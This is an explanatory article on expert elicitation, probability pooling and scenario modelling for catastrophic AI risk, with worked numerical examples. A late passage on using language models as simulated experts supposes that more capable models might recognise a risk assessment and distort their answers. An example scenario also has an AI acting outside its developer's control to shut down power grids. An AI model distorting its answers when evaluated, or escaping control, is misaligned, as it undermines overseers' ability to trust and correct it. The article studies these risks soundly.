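# Structured expert elicitation and system modelling for catastrophic risks from advanced AI

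## What is a structured risk model, and why build one?

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. A structured risk model consists of variables, the relationships between them, and a rule for turning judgments about the parts into a statement about the outcome. Analysts combine the two when an accident would be severe and past accidents are too few to yield a reliable estimate of its probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of modelling to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century, with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as its first large application. Analysts have only recently applied it to advanced AI, and they still disagree about most of the basic choices.

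### A single probability

The quickest way to find out what experts think about an AI catastrophe is to ask each of them for one probability, which people in the field call P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that nobody has a standard method for calculating it, and that each figure is one person's overall judgment of how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, how well governments will cope, and what might fail.

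Researchers answering the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across the 1,321 answers, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. The researchers disagree, but these figures don't show what they disagree about. Two researchers might both answer 1%, one because she thinks nobody will build the dangerous kind of system, and the other because he expects it within ten years but trusts governments to contain it.

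The survey question also sets no date, and estimates change a lot with dates and definitions. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts and experienced forecasters, answered more tightly worded questions. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, also by 2050, the median expert gave a 1% chance if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single extinction probability can be informative when its time horizon, assumptions about deployment, evidence and endpoint are clear, but that otherwise its apparent precision can hide large differences between assessments.

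People can also repeat a figure without its reasons. Kauk put the survey question to 241 large language models, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' had, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echoed what humans had written, which would make their agreement weak evidence about the risk.

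### Variables and probabilities

A model breaks the one question into several smaller ones, a step known as decomposition. Each concerns a variable, which is something that can take one of a stated set of values. The wording has to be exact. For example, the same panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. This did not count, because Anthropic had already released both. An expert who had read the question as "restrict a model" rather than "restrict a release" would have been giving a probability for a different event.

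Here is a toy model with invented numbers and three yes-or-no variables: whether a dangerous AI capability exists by some agreed date, whether a developer releases a system that has it, and whether catastrophic harm follows.

- P(capability exists) = 0.5
- P(released, given that it exists) = 0.4
- P(catastrophic harm, given that it exists and a developer has released it) = 0.1

The first number is a marginal probability: the probability of one event, whatever happens to the others. The second and third are conditional probabilities, since each assumes that something else has already happened. Multiplying the first two gives 0.2, the joint probability that the capability exists and a developer releases it. Multiplying all three gives the joint probability of the whole sequence:

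0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02

If harm can come about in no other way, 0.02 is also the marginal probability of harm.

The variables in this example are dependent, meaning that learning the value of one changes the probability of another. Nobody can release a capability that doesn't exist, so the marginal probability of release is only 0.2, but it rises to 0.4 if the capability is known to exist. An analyst who overlooked this dependence and multiplied the three marginal probabilities would get 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.002, which is ten times too low.

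A second expert gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.25 for the same three questions, so her product is also 0.02. If the two experts were asked for only one number, their identical answers would hide the fact that he doubts release would do much damage, while she doubts the capability will arrive. If a laboratory then demonstrates the capability, the first input becomes 1 for both of them. The probability of harm rises from 0.02 to 0.04 for the first expert and to 0.2 for the second.

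Something similar can happen with real forecasts. The panel's median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Suppose two people accept both of those conditional figures and, for simplicity, treat slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. The one who gives rapid progress a 25% chance should put the overall risk at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The one who gives it 75% should say 8%. They differ by a factor of two and have no disagreement at all about how dangerous AI is, only about how fast it is coming. (The 2% and the 10% are medians across a group, so perhaps no member of the panel holds exactly that pair of views.)

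### Scenarios with several levels

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events leading from one hazard, or source of risk, to a concrete harm. Its concept of risk comes from Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The toy model answers the first two, but the third requires an estimate of the loss. If the harm would kill ten million people on average, a probability of 0.02 means 200,000 expected deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the same multiplication and adds that it doesn't determine how to value the loss of humanity's whole future.

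Many AI scenarios don't fit on a single chain of technical events, because what happens to the technology depends on companies and governments. A layered scenario is one whose outcome depends on variables at several levels. Here is an example with three:

- At the technical level, an AI system can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids, without human help.
- At the organisational level, its developer releases it after a hurried safety test.
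- At the international level, two rival states are racing to deploy such systems, and neither will wait for the other.

The system then acts outside its developer's control and shuts down the power grids of several countries. If the international variable is changed from a race to an agreement on testing, the developer is under less pressure to hurry.

The toy model can include this extra level. Suppose a race and an agreement are equally likely, and the probability of release, given that the capability exists, is 0.6 in a race and 0.2 under an agreement. The average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, as before, so the overall probability of harm is still 0.02. But the model now also gives the probability of harm in each case, 0.03 with a race and 0.01 with an agreement, which a diplomat can use. The calculation assumes that a race affects only the decision to release, which is doubtful, since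 rivals who hurry their testing probably hurry their research too.

A question that allows only one cause cannot capture these relations. Kauk asked the language models to pick the most likely primary cause from four: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures, and rogue AI (loss of control over the systems). The prompt mentioned that causes can interact, but the models still had to choose one. At their default settings, they chose rogue AI in 88% of answers. The power-grid scenario contains three of the four causes, each helping to bring about the next.

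### Structure and numbers

Building a structured risk model involves two tasks. The first is to fix the structure: which variables the model contains, what values they can take, which ones influence which, and how the parts combine. The second is to supply the numbers. Touzet and colleagues call these tasks scenario building and risk estimation, and they complain that most published AI work does one without the other. Developers, for instance, only measure what their AI models can do. In the toy model, such a test would help mainly with the first input and would not supply the other two.

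Modellers choose the structure before they estimate the probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warn that modellers find it hard to revisit later. More careful estimates can't correct a structure that leaves out a path to harm, and an omission that barely changes the total risk can still make the model badly wrong about the effect of a policy. The toy model, for example, assumes that harm requires a release. Suppose instead that someone could steal the system from a developer who had decided to keep it private, that the probability of theft is 0.1, and that the chance of harm afterwards is still 0.1. The new path adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003, which raises the total only from 0.02 to 0.023. But if a government asks what a complete ban on release would achieve, the original model gives a remaining risk of zero, while the model that includes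 theft gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, about a fifth of the risk before the ban.

Modellers can use several kinds of structure, including trees of events and Bayesian networks, which are graphs that give each variable a table of conditional probabilities. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which kind suits which AI risk, and they point out that results are hard to compare when two groups model the same scenario with different structures.

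### Chance and ignorance

A probability of 0.1 can express two kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which comes from inherent randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Its example is a detector that sometimes raises a false alarm. Engineers may be unsure how often this happens, and they can test the detector to find out. Even when they know the rate, whether it will raise a false alarm today is a matter of chance.

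The third input of the toy model, 0.1, could express either chance or ignorance. If it expresses chance, each release of such a system has an independent one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. If it expresses ignorance, experts see one chance in ten that systems of this kind always cause a catastrophe and nine in ten that they never do. The two readings give the same probability for a single release but not for ten. On the first reading, the probability of at least one catastrophe in ten releases is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. On the second, it stays at 10%, because either every release causes a catastrophe or none does. After one harmless release, the risk of the next is still 0.1 on the first reading but zero on the second. Real cases presumably mix the two.

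The National Research Council's *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000) describes the same effect in rivers. High flows in one year balance low flows in another, but an analyst who overestimates the average flow overestimates it in every year of the calculation. The council also calls the distinction between chance and ignorance "hypothetical", because it depends on the analyst's model. If atmospheric science could one day forecast floods accurately, what now counts as chance would turn out to have been ignorance. The council further divides ignorance into uncertainty about a model's numbers, or parameters, and uncertainty about its structure, including the variables it leaves out.

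Touzet and colleagues think most of the uncertainty about advanced AI comes from ignorance. There is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot inspect the systems, and even the developers have no blueprint of how a trained model works inside. Research can in principle reduce this kind of uncertainty, but the National Academies caution that better information sometimes increases uncertainty by revealing sources of it that nobody had recognised.

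### The case for modelling, and the main worry

Most people who build these models don't claim that the final number will be accurate. They build models partly because doing so makes their assumptions visible. Anyone can look at the toy model and object that it leaves out theft, which is hard to do with a bare "2%". Jackson and colleagues think the work is useful even before anyone supplies numbers, because it reveals missing evidence and the steps on which a whole scenario depends. As the two experts illustrated, a model can also show where people disagree, and so suggest what research might settle the disagreement.

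A structured model can also help compare measures for reducing risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts directly rated 24 AI risks over the next five years, as judged in late 2025. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, the number fell to five. This suggests that the experts expect mitigation to help a great deal, but they judged the measures as a bundle, so the ratings don't show how much each one helps. A model with a separate variable for each measure could show this, if its structure is right. Jackson and colleagues add that two models can disagree widely about expected damage and still rank the measures in the same order, which is enough for some decisions.

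The main worry is that a model can give precise numbers without the evidence to support them. The toy model's inputs are all made up, yet its output of 0.02 looks like a finding. Halving the three original inputs gives 0.0025, and doubling them gives 0.16. Errors of that size would be unremarkable for events nobody has ever observed, yet they produce a 64-fold range. Touzet and colleagues favour putting numbers on AI risk, but they also warn of quantitative bias, the habit of giving numbers too much weight because they seem exact. Some participants in the workshop feared that more detailed models would produce a "false sense of accuracy", since every added variable needs another judgment and the evidence doesn't grow to match.

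Some sceptics go further and argue that nobody can validly assign a probability to an AI catastrophe, because a valid probability needs prior occurrences and known mechanisms. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments that speakers make about AI risk, attributes this view to only two of them. The objection is still serious, and it applies to a single figure as much as to a model. The usual reply is that a probability can express a degree of belief, which people may hold about an event that has never happened and revise as evidence comes in. This reply justifies assigning probabilities but doesn't show that the numbers are any good. A modeller can say that decision-makers will rely on somebody's judgment anyway, so they should be able to see its parts. A critic can answer that a minister who would have dismissed one expert's guess may well defer to the same guess when it is presented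 as the output of a model with forty variables.

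## How are judgments drawn from experts and combined?

Most of the numbers in a structured risk model are people's guesses, and people make common mistakes when they guess. They give ranges that are too narrow, stay close to the first figure they hear, and defer to senior or outspoken colleagues in meetings. An elicitation protocol is a fixed procedure meant to limit these mistakes. The common protocols differ mainly in whether experts talk to one another and whether they are tested before their answers are combined.

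### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. In its classic form, the experts never meet. A coordinator sends everyone the same questions, collects their answers and reasons, removes the names and sends back a summary. The experts can then revise their answers. After a few rounds, the coordinator reports the median or the mean. Anonymity prevents experts from deferring to rank, and the written reasons show when two people disagree only because they read the question differently. But answers can also converge because people drift towards the middle of the summary without having learned anything.

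The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, which the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, relies on discussion instead. A typical session runs like this:

1. A facilitator circulates the evidence and trains the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values of the quantity, then a median, then the quartiles (the values with a 25% and a 75% chance of being too high).
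3. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers, shows all the curves together and asks the experts to explain the differences.
4. The group agrees on one distribution. The experts don't have to share it as a personal belief. They are asked what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion.
5. The facilitator reads back what the distribution implies, for example a 5% chance of more than 80 deaths, and the group adjusts it if that looks wrong.

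SHELF therefore needs no formula for averaging experts, but a lot depends on the facilitator, and a forceful member can still pull the group.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines features of both. Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group, then privately give second answers, which an analyst combines mathematically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisation SaferAI applied the protocol to AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values (a three-point estimate), then said how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people asked for a 90% range usually give one that is too narrow.

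The analyst then has to convert the ranges to the same confidence level. A common rule scales each side of the range in proportion to the confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 40 and she is 60% confident that the true value is between 20 and 70, her 90% range extends 1.5 times as far from 40 on each side, from 10 to 85. Murray and colleagues instead fitted a probability distribution to the four answers.

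This process takes a lot of time. SaferAI's human study covered one attack scenario with ten uncertain factors. The experts estimated each factor at five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to give 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a reason. To save effort, SaferAI did not ask about any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

### Two ways to pool

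Unless the group has agreed on one answer, someone has to combine the experts' probabilities into one, which is called pooling. The linear pool is a weighted average. If one expert says 1% and another says 20%, equal weights give 10.5%.

The logarithmic pool multiplies instead. The analyst raises each probability to the power of the expert's weight and multiplies the results, does the same for the probability that the event won't happen, and rescales the two so that they add up to one:

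- event: √(0.01 × 0.20) = 0.045
- no event: √(0.99 × 0.80) = 0.890
- pooled probability: 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.890) = 0.048

The choice of rule more than halves the estimated risk, and it matters even more when one expert is very confident. If the first expert lowers her estimate from 1% to 0.01%, the linear pool falls only from 10.5% to 10.0%, while the logarithmic pool falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. If she says zero, the logarithmic pool is zero whatever anyone else thinks.

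Each rule has a property that the other lacks. With the logarithmic pool, the order of pooling and updating on new evidence does not matter. Suppose both experts learn of a test result that is four times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. The logarithmic pool gives 17% whether the experts update before the analyst pools their probabilities or the analyst pools first and then updates. The linear pool gives 27% if the experts update first and 32% if the analyst pools first.

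The linear pool does better when a question has parts. Suppose one expert puts catastrophe through misuse at 1% and through accident at 19%, and another says 19% and 1%. Both think the total is 20%, and the linear pool agrees. But if the analyst pools the three outcomes (misuse, accident, neither) logarithmically, the two kinds of catastrophe come to only 9.8% together. Since a structured model is largely a device for splitting questions into parts, this is an awkward property. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who study the theory of group decisions, defend logarithmic pooling for experts who share the same evidence. Experts on AI risk often share some of it and not the rest, so their argument doesn't settle the choice. (Whether to pool before or after multiplying the parts of a model is a separate problem, which involves dependence.)

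### Testing the experts: Cooke's classical model

Equal weighting gives a poor judge of uncertainty as much influence as a good one. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he developed in the 1980s, instead weights experts by their performance on test questions. Analysts have since used it for volcanoes, nuclear safety and foodborne disease. Along with the real questions, experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. They give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every question, without discussing their numbers with each other.

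The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert's percentiles are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Calibration is the agreement between these stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Write p for the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), s for the observed shares, and N for the number of test questions. The model measures the gap between them as

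D = Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / pⱼ)

and then takes

calibration score C = P(χ² ≥ 2ND)

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Take an expert who answers ten test questions, with the true values falling 2, 3, 3, 2 in the bins:

- D = 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.311
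- 2ND = 20 × 0.311 = 6.2
- C = 0.10

Four of the ten true values fell outside her 90% ranges, where a calibrated expert would expect one, but with so few questions this may have been bad luck. A pattern of 1, 4, 4, 1 scores 0.83. A pattern of 3, 2, 2, 3, with one more miss at each end than hers, scores 0.002, which is less than a fiftieth of her score. The score also depends on the number of questions. Twenty questions that fall 4, 6, 6, 4 have the same proportions as her ten but score 0.006, because bad luck is a less plausible explanation over more questions. Experts therefore have to answer the same number of questions for their scores to be comparable.

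An expert could achieve good calibration with uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores information. For each question, the analyst sets an overall range somewhat wider than everything the experts said, and works out what share r of that range each of an expert's four bins covers. Then

information score I = the average over questions of Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / rⱼ)

Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100. An expert with percentiles of 10, 30 and 60 divides the range into bins that cover 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of it, and scores 0.41. An expert with percentiles of 40, 45 and 50 scores 1.76. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, analysts usually measure these shares on a logarithmic scale.

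The weight is the product of the two scores, unless calibration falls below a cutoff α:

w = C × I if C ≥ α, otherwise w = 0

The analyst tries different cutoffs and keeps the one whose pooled answer has the highest product of calibration and information. The analyst then divides the weights by their total and uses them in a linear pool.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each expert's information score is the same on every question. Multiplying calibration by information gives the narrow expert with the 2, 3, 3, 2 pattern 0.10 × 1.76 = 0.18, and the wide one with 1, 4, 4, 1 gets 0.83 × 0.41 = 0.34. Their weights are therefore about one third and two thirds. A second narrow expert with 3, 2, 2, 3 would get under 1%, even without a cutoff. Information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, so calibration mostly determines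 the weights.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Experts' scores on the test vary widely. Between 2006 and 2015, analysts using the classical model carried out 33 professionally commissioned studies involving 320 experts. Of those experts, 227 had calibration scores below 0.05 and half scored below 0.005, so the expert with four misses in ten would have been among the better ones. In 25 of the studies, at least one expert reached 0.05. Reputation doesn't seem to be a good guide to who will score well. In the few studies where experts rated one another, those with higher ratings tended to do worse on the test, and weighting experts by how often other researchers cited them did about as well as weighting them equally.

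Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, argued in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) that it proves little when performance weights score well on the same questions used to set them. He removed one test question at a time, set the weights from the remaining questions and tested the pooled forecast on the question he had removed. Performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily happen by chance.

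Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and the example above shows why. Removing a question that the 2, 3, 3, 2 expert missed raises her calibration score on the other nine to 0.27, while removing one she got right lowers it to 0.06. She therefore has the most influence on the questions she got wrong.

Removing several questions at once weakens this effect. In 2014 Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible division of the questions (1,022 for ten questions) into a training set, used to fix the weights, and a test set, used to evaluate them. Performance weights did better, but many of these divisions have training sets too small to tell good experts from bad. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke, 2017) therefore used only the divisions with 80% of the questions in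 the training set. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001.

This is fairly good evidence, though for a narrower claim than "tested experts are more accurate". On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted pool had only about three quarters of the calibration score of the equal-weight pool. It scored higher overall because it was about twice as informative. Someone setting a safety limit might reasonably prefer the equal-weight pool's wider, better-calibrated answer. The comparison also covers only test questions, because the answers to the real ones rarely arrive in time.

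The 33 studies provide clearer evidence against the popular shortcut of averaging experts' percentiles rather than their probabilities. If one expert's 90% range is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90, averaging the endpoints gives 45 to 55, a range both experts consider very unlikely. In 18 of the 33 studies, averaging percentiles produced a calibration score below 0.05.

Good test questions are hard to find for AI catastrophe. They have to come from the experts' own field, because an early study found that performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict performance on professional ones. An analyst could ask about next year's benchmark scores or the number of reported AI-assisted intrusions, but no one knows whether people who do well on those questions also judge unprecedented disasters well.

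### A Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the largest recent Delphi exercise on AI risk, which used no test questions. The exercise ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. The 24 risks came from an existing catalogue and ranged from privacy loss to AI systems pursuing unintended goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations". Before the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them.

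The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual had these mean probabilities of a catastrophic outcome:

| Risk | Probability | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

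With mitigations, the first two fell to 12%, centralisation of power to 11% and competitive dynamics to 7%. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

These figures are equal-weight linear pools, so a worried minority can raise them substantially. If one rater in five says 75% and the others say 5%, the mean is 19%. Experts in the study disagreed most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic end. The intervals in the table show how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't allow for the possibility that the whole group is wrong. MIT's web summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, but the paper more carefully describes its numbers as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

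Raters also interpret "catastrophic" differently. The term covers a worldwide collapse of democracy as well as mass deaths and huge financial losses, so two experts who both answer 20% may have very different events in mind.

Even if all 24 ratings are accurate, they don't form a system model, because they don't describe how the risks depend on one another. The study didn't collect estimates of the probability that at least one catastrophe happens, and that probability can't be calculated from the ratings alone. For the five risks in the table, it would be 21.5% if the less likely catastrophes happened only when the most likely one did, 63% if the five were independent, and 90% if no two could happen together. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon arguably belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

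Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, differs from the other items on the list because it is a cause of some of them. It does harm largely by making developers release unsafe systems. The researchers didn't ask experts for the probability of a weapons catastrophe either with a race or without one, so we can't tell from their results how ending the race would change that risk. Nor can we tell from the mitigation scenario, because its description was deliberately brief and experts may have imagined different policies.

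### Whom to ask

The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, and its organisers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. They also cite research in which domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they defined a catastrophe as killing at least 800 million people, rather than the panel's one million. The choice of people therefore can't fully explain the gap between the tournament and panel estimates.

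Forecasters with a good record have shown that they can put sensible numbers on near-term events. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought some forecasters could compete with specialists on certain tasks, but doubted whether this would carry over to highly technical questions, such as how much a particular AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack. People who know both the attack and the AI are the best source for that, but there are very few of them. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. It used forecasters in a supporting role, to run the discussion and probe the experts' reasoning.

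Researchers are trying language models mainly because experts are scarce. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and compared its estimates for a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies with those of the nine human experts. For probabilities, such as the chance that one step of the attack succeeds, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

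The model multiplies these factors, so the gaps compound. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of 37. In the study, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

The human estimates are an imperfect benchmark here. One of the nine experts gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline they had been shown, and another gave identical answers for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts also made a mistake. The question stated that an AI able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones, so its help to an attacker should never fall as the tasks get harder, but some of their estimates did fall. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, which is unsurprising because all five are the same model under different names. An analyst who treats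 this narrow spread as real consensus will report too little uncertainty.

A deeper objection is circularity, since Jackson and colleagues point out that the estimator has the same kind of architecture as the systems whose risk it is estimating. If language models underrate what language models can do for an attacker, the risk estimate will contain the same error. More capable systems might also recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and distort their answers. SaferAI's low estimates aren't evidence of such distortion. The simulated experts' stated reason was doubt that skill at the benchmark's capture-the-flag puzzles, a kind of hacking exercise, would carry over to real attacks, which is a reasonable view.

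SaferAI did check its estimator in other ways. The estimates changed sensibly when the attackers became more skilled or the defences stronger, and the estimator's trends and reasoning closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. These results suggest that the estimates are coherent, but they don't show whether the estimates are right, especially as the two human groups disagreed. Cooke's kind of test would help, and it is as easy to give to a language model as to a person. The answers to the test questions would need to have become known only after the model's training, since otherwise the model might score well just because it had read them.

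## How does a group decide which variables matter and how they interact?

Every elicitation protocol starts from a list of questions, and someone has to choose them. Scenario writers have argued since the 1960s about whether that choice needs a formal method. Herman Kahn, the American strategist who created the modern scenario, thought formal techniques distracted people from thinking about the problem. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, argues for a formal method by counting the possibilities. Ten factors can influence one another in 90 ways, and if each can develop in three ways, there are about 59,000 combinations. Psychological experiments suggest that people can keep track of only about seven interacting items at once, and perhaps fewer. Someone working by intuition will therefore consider only a few combinations and can't know what they have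 missed.

### Morphological analysis

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer who worked in California, developed morphological analysis in the 1940s and used it to search for new types of jet engine. The group lists the dimensions of a problem and gives each one a few possible states. A combination takes one state from every dimension. Suppose a group studying AI attacks on power grids chooses these:

- Relations between two rival states: open race, informal restraint or verified agreement
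- Testing before release: none, by the developer or by independent inspectors
- AI systems that can attack a grid without human help: absent or present

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The group then does a cross-consistency check, asking whether each pair of states from different dimensions can exist together. There are (3 × 3) + (3 × 2) + (3 × 2) = 21 pairs.

If the group decides that an open race rules out independent inspectors, because neither side would let them in, it can remove two combinations, one with grid-attacking systems and one without. That leaves 16. If it also decides that a verified agreement rules out grid-attacking systems, it can remove three more, one for each kind of testing, which leaves 13.

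In an example this small, checking the pairs takes more work than checking the combinations, but the number of combinations grows much faster. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, calculates that nine dimensions with four states each have 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs.

Tom Ritchey, who did much to computerise the method in the 1990s, has an outside facilitator ask the group about each pair. The group marks the pair as possible, possible but awkward, or impossible, and writes down the reason. In a project for the Swedish rescue services on accidents with hazardous materials, the facilitator asked whether a service with a full preparedness plan could have staff with only basic training, and the group said no.

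These discussions also change the list of variables. If two neighbouring states receive the same marks throughout, the group can merge them. If nobody can answer a question because a state covers too much, the group splits the state. Ritchey calls the check a "garbage detector" because a first attempt usually exposes concepts that are too vague to use.

A group can rule out a pair for three reasons. Its two parts may contradict each other logically, as "only largest cities" and equal shelter quality for everyone did in a study of Swedish bomb shelters. The pair may conflict with what people know about the world, as a plan to prevent earthquakes does. Or the group may judge that the pair ought not to happen. Fire chiefs in the hazardous-materials project ruled out giving specialised equipment to untrained crews for this reason, although they knew it was possible.

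A group modelling catastrophes should be wary of that third kind, since bad policy is part of what it is studying. In the grid example, the claim that an agreement excludes dangerous systems may be wrong, because governments break agreements. Ritchey also lets groups exclude pairs that seem highly improbable. That is sensible for planning a rescue service, but it could remove the combinations that lead to a disaster.

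Another common mistake is to rule out too many pairs of values. Two dimensions may affect each other only through a third, and a group that also adds a direct conflict between them counts the same constraint twice. Ritchey therefore has groups first ask whether two dimensions are directly connected and, if they aren't, skip all the pairs of values between them.

The group ends up with a set of combinations that it considers possible, usually 1–10% of the original number. Models of the distant future often keep far more, because people can confidently exclude so few. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes how the group can then fix one or more dimensions and see which states remain possible in the others. Researchers have also applied the method to AI, for example in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022).

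The remaining combinations have no probabilities, and the result doesn't show what causes what. Checking pairs can also miss a conflict among three conditions. For example, a developer with few testers can release a system quickly or test it thoroughly, but not both, while one with more testers could do both. Each pair of "few testers", "quick release" and "thorough testing" is therefore possible, so the check will keep the impossible combination of all three.

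### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis adds the direction of influence between variables. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, two American forecasters, worked out the basic idea in 1966 for a game that an aluminium company gave away as a promotion. In the version that Gordon and Hayward published in 1968, experts estimated the probability of each event and how much that probability would change if another event happened. A computer then simulated the events many times. Critics objected that experts' judgments were too rough to support such elaborate calculations.

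Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, describes a simpler version, which he developed in 2001. Experts don't give any probabilities. They judge how strongly each state of one variable promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. Here is a small matrix with invented scores, in which each row shows the influence of one state on the states in the columns:

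| Influence of ↓ on → | Race | Agreement | Hurried testing | Thorough testing | Frequent incidents | Rare incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | | | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement | | | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hurried testing | +1 | −1 | | | +2 | −2 |
| Thorough testing | −1 | +1 | | | −2 | +2 |
| Frequent incidents | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Rare incidents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

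The experts who made this matrix think that a race leads to hurried testing, which causes incidents and makes the rival hurry too, and that frequent incidents frighten both sides into an agreement.

To test a scenario, the analyst takes the rows for its three states and adds up each column. For a race with hurried testing and frequent incidents, the totals are:

- race: +1 − 2 = −1, agreement: −1 + 2 = +1
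- hurried testing: +2, thorough testing: −2
- frequent incidents: +2, rare incidents: −2

A scenario is self-consistent if each of its states scores at least as high as the alternatives. This one fails, because the other variables favour an agreement over a race. An agreement with thorough testing and rare incidents scores +1, +2 and +2 and passes. The other six scenarios fail. In symbols, write Cᵢⱼ(k, l) for the influence of state k of variable i on state l of variable j, and zᵢ for the state of variable i in the scenario. The scenario is consistent if, for every variable j and every state l,

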